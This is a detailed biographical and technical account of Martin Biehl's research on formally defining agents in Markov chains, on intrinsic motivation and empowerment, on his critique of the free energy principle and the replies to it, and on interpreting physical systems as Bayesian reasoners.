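# Martin Biehl: research career and work on the formal definition of agents

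## The doctorate at Hertfordshire: finding agents inside a system (to 2017)

Martin Biehl is an artificial life researcher who studies when part of a physical system counts as an agent, meaning something that perceives, acts and pursues goals. He wrote his doctoral thesis on that question at the University of Hertfordshire in England, completing it in 2017. By September of that year he was at Araya, a company in Tokyo, where he worked on intrinsic motivation and the free energy principle (Karl Friston's proposal that systems which persist behave as if they were inferring the causes of their sensory input). From about 2021 he worked at Cross Labs, the research institute of the Japanese company Cross Compass, on when one can interpret a physical system as having beliefs and goals.

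In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Biehl first thanks Daniel Polani for the chance to pursue this line of research and for supervision, criticism and collaboration. Chrystopher Nehaniv was his second supervisor. Earlier, Biehl had been a student of Auke Ijspeert and Karl Svozil and a member of Florentin Wörgötter's group in Göttingen, which he left because their short-term research goals did not match closely enough. He also spent two periods in Tokyo during the doctorate. Takashi Ikegami of the University of Tokyo invited him as a doctoral fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, and Nathaniel Virgo, later a co-author, invited him to the Earth-Life Science Institute as a long-term visitor. Biehl credits the interest in his research there with much of his motivation to continue it.

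### Markov chains and the perception-action loop

The thesis deals with a deliberately simple kind of universe, the multivariate Markov chain. This is a set of variables whose joint next state depends, by fixed probabilities, only on their joint present state. A familiar example is a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, where every cell of a grid is black or white and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The probabilities in the Game of Life are all 0 or 1, but a Markov chain can also include noise. The game's rules produce structures such as the glider, a small arrangement of black cells that reappears a few steps later one cell further along the diagonal. Biehl gives every cell at every time-step its own variable. A complete history of the grid, which he calls a trajectory, assigns a value to each of these variables and has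 a probability.

People who model agents usually start from something more convenient, the perception-action loop, in which an agent and its environment affect each other through sensor values and actions. Polani and Nehaniv, with Alexander Klyubin, had put the loop into probabilistic form in 2004. The simplest version has two variables at each time-step, the agent's memory and the environment's state, and the next value of each depends on the current values of both. Sensor values are derived from these variables. Two environment states count as the same perception if, whatever the memory holds, they lead to the same probabilities for the memory's next state.

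Biehl gives an example in which the memory has two possible states, the environment has three, and the memory's present state is held constant. The three environment states send the memory into its first state with probabilities *q*, *r* and *s*. If all three probabilities are equal, the environment makes no difference to the memory and the agent perceives nothing. If *q* equals *r* but *s* differs, the agent has two perceptions and cannot tell the first environment state from the second. If all three differ, it can distinguish every environment state. Actions are defined similarly, by grouping memory states according to their effect on the environment. Biehl proves that adding sensor values and actions to the model in this way leaves the joint probabilities of memory and environment unchanged, so they capture all the influence that each side has on the other and add no dynamics of their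 own.

But using the loop requires deciding in advance which variable is the agent. In a grid of cells, nothing is labelled as the agent, and in his thesis Biehl tries to define agents without such a label. Following a 2009 review by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, he takes an agent to be "a distinguished entity contained within a strictly larger system" that shows perception, action and goal-directedness. He proposes definitions of entity, perception and action in terms of the Markov chain alone, and leaves goal-directedness for later.

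A second difficulty is an old one in philosophy. An agent is supposed to make things happen, but in a Markov chain the transition probabilities produce everything that happens, which seems to leave nothing for an agent to do. Biehl reasons that either the laws do not determine everything or there are no agents in this strong sense. Yet regions of space without humans are usually "vastly less dangerous" than regions with them, although the same physics holds in both. He wanted to explain that difference in a setting formal enough that he could not fool himself about its compatibility with the laws.

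### What a definition must allow for

In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, a conference paper from the time of the Tokyo fellowship, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) gave the fullest early argument about what sort of thing inside a Markov chain could be an agent. They imagined a model of the entire biosphere, accurate enough that things corresponding to living organisms appear in some runs, and asked how one would identify a bacterium in it.

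If the model tracks particles, a fixed list of the particles that make up the bacterium will after a while no longer match it, because its metabolism releases some particles and takes in others. If the model is instead a field, with a variable for each point in space, a fixed set of variables covers one region, and a motile bacterium swims out of it. The third obstacle, counterfactual variation, appears when one runs the model again from a different start, say with the continents shifted a little. Variables that belonged to an organism in the first run may belong to none in the second. An agent that turned left in one run may also turn right in another, and then occupy different variables because of what it did.

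The authors acknowledge two weak points. An organism might correspond to an unchanging set of variables under some change of coordinates, though they know of none. Also, nobody can observe alternative histories of the real biosphere, so counterfactual variation in actual organisms is an assumption. The second point does little to weaken the argument, because the definition is for agents in Markov chains, which have alternative trajectories by construction.

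Existing proposals each met some of the requirements. A method by David Krakauer and colleagues identifies which variables belong to an individual at every time-step, so it can handle metabolism and motility. However, it relies on averages over all possible states and therefore draws the same boundary in every run. Friston's method uses Markov blankets, which are variables that make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside once their values are known. Biehl and colleagues thought it handled metabolism and counterfactual variation but were unsure whether it handled motility in field models. Randall Beer's analysis of the glider came closest to what they wanted. It dealt with all three, but it was laborious and did not formally define every notion it used.

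In the thesis Biehl turns this into a general test: a definition of entities must not rule out anything that some agent is known to do. If some agent is green, for example, a definition on which all entities are blue must be wrong. He combines metabolism and motility into one requirement, that the definition must allow an entity to change which variables it occupies, and adds that it must also allow an entity to have several parts in space and time. A set of variables can meet both requirements, since it can contain different cells at different times. But it cannot account for counterfactual variation, because the set is the same in every trajectory and only the values of its variables differ. Biehl therefore proposes that entities are spatiotemporal patterns, meaning particular values of particular variables at one or more times. A glider crossing a grid, from its first time-step to its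 last, is one such pattern.

### Which patterns are entities

Most patterns are of no interest, such as half a glider together with half of a motionless block on the far side of the grid. Biehl calls any set of patterns chosen to count as entities an entity-set. He leaves the choice open in principle, and the set could even include every pattern. His own candidate is based on the idea that every part of a real entity makes every other part more probable. For example, arms without bodies are rare compared with arms attached to bodies, and half a soap bubble lasts only a split second.

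Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability on learning something new, shows why "more probable" runs both ways here. It states that p(A given B) = p(B given A) × p(A) / p(B). Dividing by p(A) gives p(A given B) / p(A) = p(B given A) / p(B), so if B raises the probability of A by some factor, A raises the probability of B by the same factor. That factor equals p(A and B) / [p(A) × p(B)]. Biehl's measure is its logarithm, extended to any number of parts. For a pattern and one particular way of dividing it up, the specific local integration is

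log [ p(whole pattern) / product of p(parts) ].

The complete local integration is the smallest value this takes over all divisions of the pattern into two or more parts. A pattern is an ι-entity (iota-entity) if that value is above zero.

If two fair bits always agree, the pattern in which both are 1 has probability 0.5, and each bit alone has probability 0.5 of being 1. There is only one way to divide two bits, so the score is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit, and the pair is an ι-entity. If a third fair bit is added, independent of the others, the pattern 1, 1, 1 has probability 0.25. Separating the first two bits still gives a score of 1, but separating the third from the pair gives log₂(0.25 / (0.5 × 0.5)) = 0. The minimum score is therefore zero, so the three bits together are not an ι-entity, though the first two still are.

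In that last cut, the two parts are the agreeing pair and the single bit, each with probability 0.5. These probabilities multiply to 0.25, which is the probability of the whole, so the two parts are independent.

The minimum has to be taken over all divisions, not only cuts into two. For example, three bits might each equal 1 with probability 0.4, any two of them both equal 1 with probability 0.12, and all three equal 1 with probability 0.055. Every cut into two passes, since 0.055 is more than 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048, but the cut into three single bits fails, since 0.055 is less than 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. All three bits would be 1 more often if they were independent, so Biehl does not want to call this pattern one thing.

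He built the measure from existing ideas. Joseph Lizier had shown how to evaluate information measures on particular values rather than on averages, and the search through all divisions comes from Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. The main theorem is new and concerns the scores of all the ways to divide a whole trajectory. Among the divisions that score no higher than a given value, the finest consist entirely of ι-entities and single variables, and every ι-entity in the trajectory appears in some such division. In the three-bit example, the finest division scoring zero is the agreeing pair plus the leftover bit, which matches the division one would choose by eye.

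Checking every way of dividing a system's variables takes a lot of computation. Six variables can already be divided in 203 ways, and the number grows faster than exponentially. A seven-by-seven Game of Life over three time-steps has 147 variables, so a full table of trajectory probabilities would need 2¹⁴⁷ entries. In their 2016 experiments, Biehl and colleagues therefore used a four-by-four grid with its edges joined, looked only at time-steps 8 to 10, and scored only the division into single cells, which gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for integration. An all-white history scored 4.9, and the best histories scored 81.9 and 85.4. For a trajectory with a moving pattern, they searched for the highest-scoring choice of 14 cells per time-step. The best they found scored 54.4, and its cells changed as the pattern moved. When they shifted the starting grid down by one cell, the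 original choice of cells scored 39.8, while the same choice shifted down by one cell scored 54.4 again.

The last result was inevitable because the joined grid looks the same from every cell. A pattern covering 14 of 16 cells is also very unlike a glider. The authors had hoped to recover well-known Game of Life structures but did not, and they call the results inconclusive on whether the measure tracks anything that matters for agents.

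### Action and perception without a marked-off agent

The definitions of action and perception apply to any entity-set, not only to ι-entities. Biehl accepts that no pattern can make anything happen beyond what the transition probabilities produce. To define action, he instead looks at which events people call actions, and finds that they come from mechanisms that are hidden or too complicated to follow. For example, people attributed lightning to Zeus until physics explained it. On this view, an action in a Markov chain should be an event that no observer inside the system could have foreseen.

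Biehl defines actions without defining observers. An entity acts at a given time-step if the entity-set contains a second entity, in another possible trajectory, that occupies the same variables and has an identical environment at that time-step, but differs from the first at the next. Any observer in the environment is therefore in the same state whichever entity is present, and can't distinguish the two even if it once could. Biehl calls the action a value action if the two entities then occupy the same variables with different values, and an extent action if they occupy different variables. He admits that the definition is weak, because a value action need not affect the environment.

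A purely random event is also unforeseeable, but Biehl does not want to count it as anyone's action. He relies on the entity-set to exclude patterns whose parts are unrelated.

Biehl's definition of perception generalises the sorting procedure of the loop. For a given entity, he collects all entities in the set that share its past up to the present and still exist one step later. He groups these by what they look like at that next step, and calls each group a branch. Every possible environment gives each branch a probability, and two environments count as the same perception if they give the same probabilities to all branches. This yields a single answer only if two entities with a common past never occur together in one trajectory, a condition Biehl calls non-interpenetration. Otherwise the branches overlap and their probabilities do not add up to one.

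The perception-action loop provides a check on these definitions, because all possible histories of its memory variable form an entity-set. Biehl and Polani's *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, a paper for the European Conference on Artificial Life in September 2017, shows what perception and action become in this case. Perception reduces to the usual sorting of environment states, with the memory's present state held constant. Action differs from the loop's usual notion, which concerns effects on the environment. An agent in the loop has entity actions exactly when knowing the environment's present state leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state, or H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) > 0. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed that quantity in 2008 as one ingredient of autonomy, which they called non-heteronomy. It is zero for a memory that merely copies the environment, so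 such a memory never acts. It is a full bit for a memory that ignores the environment and is set by a coin flip, so random changes still count as actions.

### Two very small worlds

Biehl tested the full method on two Markov chains, each with two binary variables and three time-steps. In the first, the variables are independent and each keeps its starting value. Each of the four possible trajectories contains eight ι-entities, all scoring exactly 1 bit. None includes both variables, so the measure separates the independent processes as it should. This matches the earlier example of the agreeing bits, with one variable at different times in place of the two bits.

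The second chain adds noise. The joint state stays the same with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the three alternatives with probability 0.01. Some ι-entities now spread over both variables, some move from one to the other, and some occupy different variables in different trajectories, so the definition allows everything the general test requires. However, these entities score far lower than those that stay within one variable, and it would be hard to see a primitive organism in any of them. In both chains, some ι-entities disappear at the middle time-step and then come back. Biehl thought the tiny size of the systems might be responsible but left the matter open.

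ι-entities interpenetrate, so perception is not unique for them. Biehl could still compute it by picking one comparison entity by hand, and a different pick changed a branch probability from about 0.9897 to 0.9898. The perceptions came out the same either way in this example, but nothing guarantees that in a larger system. His remedy for the interpenetration is to keep, for each trajectory, only the entities from the single division with the lowest score, since the parts of one division cannot overlap. Another finding is more damaging to the definitions. One of the extent actions in the noisy chain involves two entities that are identical at the moment of acting, in identical surroundings, so only noise can account for the difference a step later. The entity-set was supposed to exclude such cases. Biehl considers whether the definition of action is too weak, ι-entities are too loosely connected,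 the example only looks odd, or a future definition of goals would deal with it, but he finds problems with each answer.

Biehl's thesis does not attempt to define goals, as he says in both the introduction and the conclusion. He also leaves open whether an agent's goals must be its own, such as staying in existence, or can be any goals at all. He guesses that goal-directedness should tie an entity's actions to its perceptions so that the sequence makes sense as a whole. An entity whose "actions" are noise would then not be an agent. Biehl and Polani still listed goal-directedness as missing in September 2017, and a definition of goal-directed agents came only with the later work at Cross Labs.

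## Araya in Tokyo: intrinsic motivation and the free energy principle (2017 to 2021)

After his doctorate, Biehl worked at Araya, a company that did both commercial work and research. The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai started it in 2013 with brain research and brain image analysis, according to Knowledge Capital's *World OMOSIROI Award 7th. Winner*. Kanai had studied human vision for his doctorate at Utrecht and later taught at the University of Sussex. He began working at Araya full-time in 2015, according to *Ryota Kanai* (2025), a profile by the Geneva foundation GESDA. Araya's customers were large firms that mostly wanted image recognition. In Tara Chklovski's interview *Creative Imaginative Robots* (2018), Kanai recalled a project to count the fish in a tuna farm.

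The research side had a more distant aim, described in Richard Bright's interview *Creating Artificial Consciousness* as building artificial consciousness from intrinsic motivation, deep neural networks and integrated information. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Linking Machine Intelligence to Consciousness*, the team hypothesizes that general intelligence needs mental simulation, and that any physical system capable of it must have an internal causal structure that corresponds to consciousness. The Japan Science and Technology Agency funded another of Kanai's projects, *Construction of artificial consciousness and its application in real life situations*, which aimed to create machines with experience, intention and will. Both funders also supported Biehl. His journal articles of July 2020 and February 2021 still list Araya as his affiliation.

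### Separating inference from motivation

An agent has an intrinsic motivation if it pursues a quantity that it can compute from its own sensors, actions and memory, without external reward. Active inference, Friston's theory of perception and action under the free energy principle, gives agents such a motivation but combines it with a particular way of forming beliefs and choosing actions. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), Biehl, Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge, Simón Smith and Polani asked whether these parts could be separated. They rebuilt the theory on the perception-action loop, which distinguishes the real environment from the agent's model of it.

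In their reconstruction, the agent first updates its model on everything it has sensed and done. It then predicts what would follow from each sequence of actions open to it. A function scores each prediction, and the agent favours sequences with better scores. In active inference the score is the expected free energy, which favours actions that lead to preferred sensor values and actions that reduce uncertainty about hidden states. The updating and predicting don't depend on the choice of score, so another can be used instead. The alternatives include predictive information (how much information past sensor values carry about future ones), knowledge seeking (how much the agent expects to learn about its model) and empowerment. The success of an agent with this design is therefore not evidence that organisms pursue expected free energy in particular. Biehl also wrote a short geometrical treatment,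 *Geometry of Friston's active inference* (2018), and thanked Thomas Parr, one of Friston's co-authors, for discussions of it.

Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will sense. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions A can carry to its later sensor values S′:

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

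where the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. Suppose an agent on a grid senses its own position and can step north, south, east or west without error. In open space the four steps have four different outcomes, and its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner two of the steps leave it where it is, so there are only three outcomes and the value falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Walled in on all sides, it has none.

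*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), by Francesco Massari, Biehl, Lisa Meeden and Kanai, tested whether empowerment makes an agent explore, which is not obvious because empowerment rewards control rather than novelty. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, often fails when rewards are rare, and an intrinsic reward may fill the gap. The paper compared an agent with an empowerment-inspired reward, an agent with a curiosity reward and a standard learner with no intrinsic reward in four grid worlds where rewards were sparse. Both intrinsic rewards helped to a similar extent, though four small worlds provide only limited evidence.

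*Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (2020), by Acer Chang, Biehl, Yen Yu and Kanai, all at Araya, most directly reflects Kanai's interest in consciousness. People do not experience single neurons, which are noisy, or events at scales much larger than a brain. Experience seems to vary with coarse-grained neural states, such as the firing pattern of a whole population of cells. The paper proposes the hypothesis that conscious processes are those with non-trivial informational closure at some such scale. A process is informationally closed if knowing the state of its environment would not improve a prediction of its next state from its present one. The closure is non-trivial if the process still carries information about the environment, as a good internal model would. A clock set to local time also meets both conditions, because it runs by itself and its reading carries information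 about whether it is day or night. Treating the hypothesis as a definition would therefore mean either counting the clock as slightly conscious or adding a further requirement.

### Friston's argument of 2013

In active inference, the modeller decides in advance what the agent is and gives it a model. Friston had also made the much bolder claim that such agents arise by themselves in almost any physical system, which would answer the question of Biehl's thesis. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) offered a "heuristic proof" for random dynamical systems that are ergodic, meaning that the share of time they spend in each state settles down to a fixed probability. If such a system has a Markov blanket, he argued, its internal states will appear to infer what is going on outside and to act so as to preserve themselves. He thought blankets were almost inevitable wherever forces have a short range.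 A cell has one in its membrane, but a candle flame has none because the gas leaving its surface destroys any pattern of molecules almost at once.

The proof divides the system's state into external (ψ), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (λ) coordinates, with s and a forming the blanket. It treats the systematic part of the motion, *f*, as a climb on the long-run probability density *p*:

*f* = (Γ + R) ∇ ln *p*.

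Γ is the strength of the noise, and its term points uphill, towards states that the system visits often. R adds solenoidal flow, which circles the hill at constant height. Friston rewrites the motion of a and λ as a climb that uses only their own gradients. He then supposes that λ encodes a belief about the outside, a density q(ψ | λ), and defines the free energy

F = −ln p(s, a, λ) + D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the correct one, p(ψ | s, a, λ). It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

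According to the free energy lemma, a and λ move downhill on F. Since they also move uphill on ln p(s, a, λ), D must not affect their motion, so its gradients with respect to a and λ must be zero. Friston concludes that D is at its minimum and that the belief equals the correct one. The internal states therefore "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

### The Technical Critique

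Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked this argument step by step. Biehl did the formal analysis with Felix Pollock, a physicist at Monash University. Most of their counterexamples are systems with only one coordinate of each kind. Each coordinate decays towards zero, is subject to random noise and may affect the others in proportion to its own value. These are among the simplest systems that the argument should cover, so a step that fails for them is not valid in general.

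The first problem is that Friston's papers define the blanket in two ways. The 2013 paper has an influence condition: external coordinates (ψ) do not act directly on active (a) or internal (λ) ones, and internal coordinates do not act directly on sensory (s) or external ones. Later papers have an independence condition: ψ and λ are statistically independent given s and a. Friston's 2019 monograph on the principle claimed that the influence condition implies the independence condition. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai give a counterexample in which every direct influence that the influence condition allows has strength −2/3. Their figures imply that ψ and λ still have a correlation of about 0.15 when s and a are fixed. The independence condition does not imply the influence condition either. In another system, the allowed influences have strength −1/2, and adding every forbidden influence at a strength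 of about −0.08 makes ψ and λ exactly independent given s and a. The three then grant Friston both conditions for the rest of their argument.

Even so, one cannot generally rewrite the motion of a and λ in terms of their own gradients. Doing so requires that solenoidal flow not couple them to the other coordinates or to each other, and the Critique gives an example of a system that meets both blanket conditions although solenoidal flow couples every pair of coordinates. The same system is a counterexample to the monograph's version, which kept the coupling between a and λ but dropped the coupling to s. A later paper by Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and Friston assumed that the troublesome couplings are absent. Under the influence condition, this assumption turns the system into a chain, external–sensory–active–internal. The sensory coordinate then no longer acts directly on the internal one, nor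 the active coordinate on the external one, and the Critique doubts that "sensory" and "active" are still the right words.

The counterexample to the free energy lemma is simpler. The active coordinate pushes the external one with strength 1/2, and nothing else interacts. Both blanket conditions hold, and so does Friston's rewriting of the motion. The correct belief about ψ is then a bell curve centred on a/4, so it shifts whenever a changes. A belief that depends on λ alone cannot shift with a, so D changes with a and the lemma is false. λ is pure noise here, unconnected to anything, so nobody would expect it to carry information about the external coordinate. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai also tried to rescue the lemma with the more general equations of motion, but found counterexamples there as well.

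For some systems the lemma does hold, but the conclusion about inference still does not follow. If the gradients of D with respect to a and λ are zero everywhere, D is flat in those directions, and a flat function has no particular minimum to reach. Even a true minimum need not be zero, because the family of available beliefs may not include the correct one. The example is a chain in which each coordinate pushes its neighbours with strength 1/2. The correct belief about ψ has mean s/2 and variance 1. Now let the internal state "encode" a belief with variance 1 and a fixed mean μ, whatever happens. Then

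D = ½ (μ − s/2)²,

which does not depend on a or λ, so the lemma holds. But with μ = 10 and s = 0, D is 50, and a larger μ makes it as large as one likes. The internal coordinate satisfies every equation while its supposed belief is badly wrong and never responds to the senses.

A related paper by Friston had restated the argument in generalised coordinates, which add velocities, accelerations and all higher rates of change to the description of a system. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai show how to turn an ordinary system into a system in generalised coordinates that behaves like infinitely many independent copies of the original, so the counterexamples also apply to this version of the argument.

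More recent versions of the theory avoid the last two objections by making the belief depend on the most likely value of λ given s and a, rather than on λ itself. Biehl and his co-authors object that this value is a function of the blanket, so it can contain no information that the blanket lacks, and it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the inside of the system. They treat the newer theory as a different proposal that their proofs do not cover. They also state that the general ideas may still be worth pursuing, and that their critique does not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. The active inference agents in Biehl's 2018 paper are models of this kind.

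### The reply

A first version of the Critique circulated in January 2020, and Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in February with *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. Their reply was published in August 2021. It opens cheerfully with the admission that "no one likes to be told that they have made mistakes". They say that some of the Critique's observations are correct but that none undermines the principle.

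Friston and colleagues concede that neither blanket condition implies the other. They say the principle applies only where both hold and the blanket arises from sparse coupling. Early formulations had not made this explicit, and they call much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission". They also acknowledge at least one technical error in the 2019 monograph. They replace the old assumption with a form of motion sufficient for a blanket, in which the internal and active coordinates have no solenoidal coupling with the external and sensory coordinates.

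They reject the counterexamples as falling outside this form. They are right about the example with the single push from a to ψ, which has exactly the coupling they now exclude. They also discount the disproof of the lemma because, they argue, beliefs belong to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to the internal state at a given moment. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because the Critique had exempted that version, but they disagree about whether it is the same theory.

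The chain example is harder to dismiss, because it has no solenoidal flow and fits the new form. Friston and colleagues answer that the size of D does not matter. If D is roughly constant, subtracting it leaves the motion unchanged, and one can still describe the motion as approximate inference. They admit that nothing guarantees that D is roughly constant. One can also stipulate that the belief is correct, which makes the inference exact, but then one can't specify how internal states encode it. They write that the principle claims only that one can always read self-organisation as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that self-organisation minimises free energy. That reading holds only on average.

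This supports the equations better than the interpretation. In the chain, a and λ move the same way whether the belief has its mean fixed at 10 or is the correct one. If both readings are acceptable, the motion of the internal state is no evidence that it has inferred anything. The reply's example is a mercury thermometer, with the air temperature as external state and the height of the column as internal state. One can read the column as inferring the temperature because its height tracks the temperature, but the chain shows that the lemma does not require such tracking.

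### What later work made of the dispute

The reply left open how many systems meet its conditions. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) calculated the answer for weakly coupled linear systems. To first order in the coupling strength, the influence condition produces a blanket. At second order, extra terms connect inside and outside, and they cancel only for special choices of parameters. Removing the solenoidal coupling between the four kinds of coordinate has a stricter requirement, that they influence each other symmetrically. Living things generally don't meet it, because their effect on their surroundings differs from their surroundings' effect on them.

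Miguel Aguilera and his co-authors also criticised falling back on averages. The average motion through a state leaves out the system's history, and in their simulations it diverged from the motion of the most likely external state. They compared this to evolutionary fitness. Even if a population maximises fitness on average, one can infer little from that about what a particular animal will do next.

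Friston's side accepted part of this. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket, and they derive when it does for systems whose long-run density is Gaussian. In the linear case, with the reply's restriction on solenoidal coupling, there is a blanket exactly when the solenoidal coupling between external and sensory coordinates, multiplied by the statistical dependence between sensory and internal ones, is zero. In a large system where everything interacts only with its neighbours, both factors consist mostly of zeros, so their product is probably zero. They leave testing this in realistic models to future work. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, dispute parts of the analysis by Aguilera and colleagues but say the conversations around it have improved understanding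 of the principle.

Work on the theory also became more careful about its starting assumptions. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) take the blanket and the steady state as given and identify a wide class of systems whose internal states then appear to infer external ones. This claim is weaker than the near-inevitability claimed in 2013, but they can prove it. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), Da Costa recalls realising as a student that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous underpinnings, and describes his doctoral work as supplying them.

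Markov blankets remain controversial. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses an objection much like the one Biehl, Ikegami and Polani raised in 2016, that a fixed set of variables cannot follow an organism that exchanges matter with its surroundings. It offers a method for detecting blankets that move, and presents the debate as resolved. But finding a moving boundary does not settle whether anything inside it holds beliefs. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (October 2026) recounts the complaint that the literature conflates statistical blankets with blankets that restrict the flow of influence, which is close to the distinction between the Critique's two conditions. The paper still treats the blanket as something to test for, in a simulated chemical reaction whose spots grow and divide.

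## Cross Labs: when a system can be read as having beliefs and goals (2021 to 2024)

Cross Labs does basic research on the mathematics of natural and artificial intelligence. Cross Compass founded it in 2019, according to GoodAI's *A new kind of open-ended environment* (2021). Cross Compass dates from 2015, develops deep-learning software and has a strong reputation among manufacturers, according to Technology Decisions' *Epson, Cross Compass partner on AI* (2019). An undated profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists Olaf Witkowski as director of research at Cross Labs. He works on artificial life and did his doctorate under Takashi Ikegami, Biehl's former host at the University of Tokyo.

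Biehl moved to Cross Labs around the end of 2021. In April of that year he was still at Araya, leading a project with Nathaniel Virgo and Acer Chang on how agents with different goals interact and when a group of them forms an agent with its own goal (GoodAI, *Creating a new framework for multi-agent AI systems*, 2021). *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) still lists him at Araya, but *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) lists him at Cross Labs.

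From November 2021 to July 2024, Virgo and Biehl led a project funded by the John Templeton Foundation. Virgo worked at the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) in Tokyo, and Biehl was a senior research scientist at Cross Labs. In their summary, on ELSI's *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, they ask when one can view a physical system as an agent that learns from its inputs and chooses actions accordingly. They answer that "to some extent we have a choice", but that some systems do not allow such a view. They planned to map which properties of a system allow which interpretations and to work out how complex agents arise from simpler components. They also hoped to help explain why goal-directed agents exist in the physical world at all.

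In his thesis, Biehl started from an entire universe and looked for the patterns in it that are agents, with ι-entities as his candidates. In the papers from this period, he and his coauthors instead start from a system already marked off from its surroundings, and ask which descriptions of it as an agent are consistent with its dynamics. Biehl and Virgo treat identifying the boundary as a separate problem, and cite Biehl's 2016 paper with Ikegami and Polani as a step towards solving it.

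### Machines and interpretation maps

The 2021 paper defines a machine as a set of states, a set of possible inputs, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and input. The inputs come from an outside world that is not part of the definition. To interpret the machine as having beliefs, an observer chooses a hidden variable, a model, and an interpretation map. The hidden variable is something in the world that the machine cannot access directly, such as the bias of a coin. The model gives the probability of each input for each value of the hidden variable. The interpretation map is a function that assigns each state of the machine a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden variable.

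The choice is not free, because the beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires. Let ψ(h | y) be the probability of hypothesis h in the belief assigned to state y, and φ(s | h) the probability of input s if h is true. Whenever the machine can move from state y to state y′ on receiving s, the consistency equation requires that, for every h,

ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = p(s | y) ψ(h | y′).

Here p(s | y) is the average of φ(s | h) over the belief in state y, which is the predicted probability of the input. Dividing both sides by p(s | y) gives Bayes' rule, with ψ(h | y) as the belief before the input and ψ(h | y′) as the belief after it.

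Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that counts heads and tails. After two heads and one tail, its state is (2,1). If h is the coin's unknown probability of landing heads, this state can be read as the belief Beta(3,2), a distribution over h with density proportional to h²(1 − h) and mean 3/5. Another head moves the machine to (3,1), which by the same rule is read as Beta(4,2), with density proportional to h³(1 − h) and mean 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because it multiplies the old density by h, the probability of a head. A tail would multiply it by 1 − h and lead to (2,2), or Beta(3,3).

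Other interpretation maps are inconsistent with the machine's dynamics. For example, one map might take (2,1) to express certainty that the coin lands heads exactly two-thirds of the time. No flip can change a belief held with certainty, but another head moves the machine to (3,1), which would express certainty that the coin lands heads three-quarters of the time.

Unlike a coin's bias, many hidden variables, such as a moving animal's position, change between inputs. The correct update is then Bayesian filtering, which also accounts for this change. For each current hidden state, the model now gives the joint probability of the next hidden state and the input, and the left side of the equation becomes a sum over current hidden states. The paper proves that if a deterministic machine satisfies this equation at each step, its beliefs are also correct after any sequence of inputs. The paper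 states its definitions in category theory, so they cover both discrete and continuous variables.

When the hidden variable is fixed and the machine is deterministic, the equation matches Bart Jacobs's definition of a conjugate prior, a family of beliefs in which Bayesian updating always produces another member of the family. For example, updating a Beta distribution after a coin flip gives another Beta distribution. Statisticians know many such families, and each one provides a machine with a consistent interpretation. Biehl and Kanai had studied one of these families in this way at Araya in 2020.

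### What the equation permits

The real environment does not appear in the equation, so a machine's beliefs can be consistent but wrong. If the coin counter receives strictly alternating heads and tails, its state will come to represent near-certainty that the coin is fair, and will never reflect the pattern. Friston's theory derives the model from the real environment's long-run probabilities, but Virgo and colleagues do not need to assume that such probabilities exist.

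In the chain example from the *Technical Critique*, the supposed belief never responds to the senses. It therefore fails the consistency equation under any model in which the senses carry information that should change it. Virgo and colleagues find counterparts of the machine, the model and the interpretation map in Friston's theory, but they do not know whether these satisfy another kind of consistency equation, perhaps one for approximate inference.

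Every machine, even a stone, has at least one consistent but uninteresting interpretation. If the hidden variable has only one possible value, every state expresses certainty in that value and no input can change that belief. Some machines allow only beliefs that never change. Suppose a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other, whatever the input. Every state it might enter after an input must express the correct updated belief, and it might enter any of them, so they must all express the same belief. In the noisy chain, one of the small worlds in Biehl's thesis, if one variable is the machine and the other its input, every transition has nonzero probability, so no input can change the machine's beliefs.

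A non-trivial interpretation of a finite machine therefore requires some transitions to be strictly impossible, and the probabilities of the others make no difference. This condition is very hard for a physical system to meet. If the coin counter missed one head in a million, it could remain in (2,1) after a head. That state would then have to represent both Beta(3,2) and Beta(4,2), and the interpretation would fail. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate inference, but the paper does not provide any, and without them the theory hardly applies to noisy systems such as cells.

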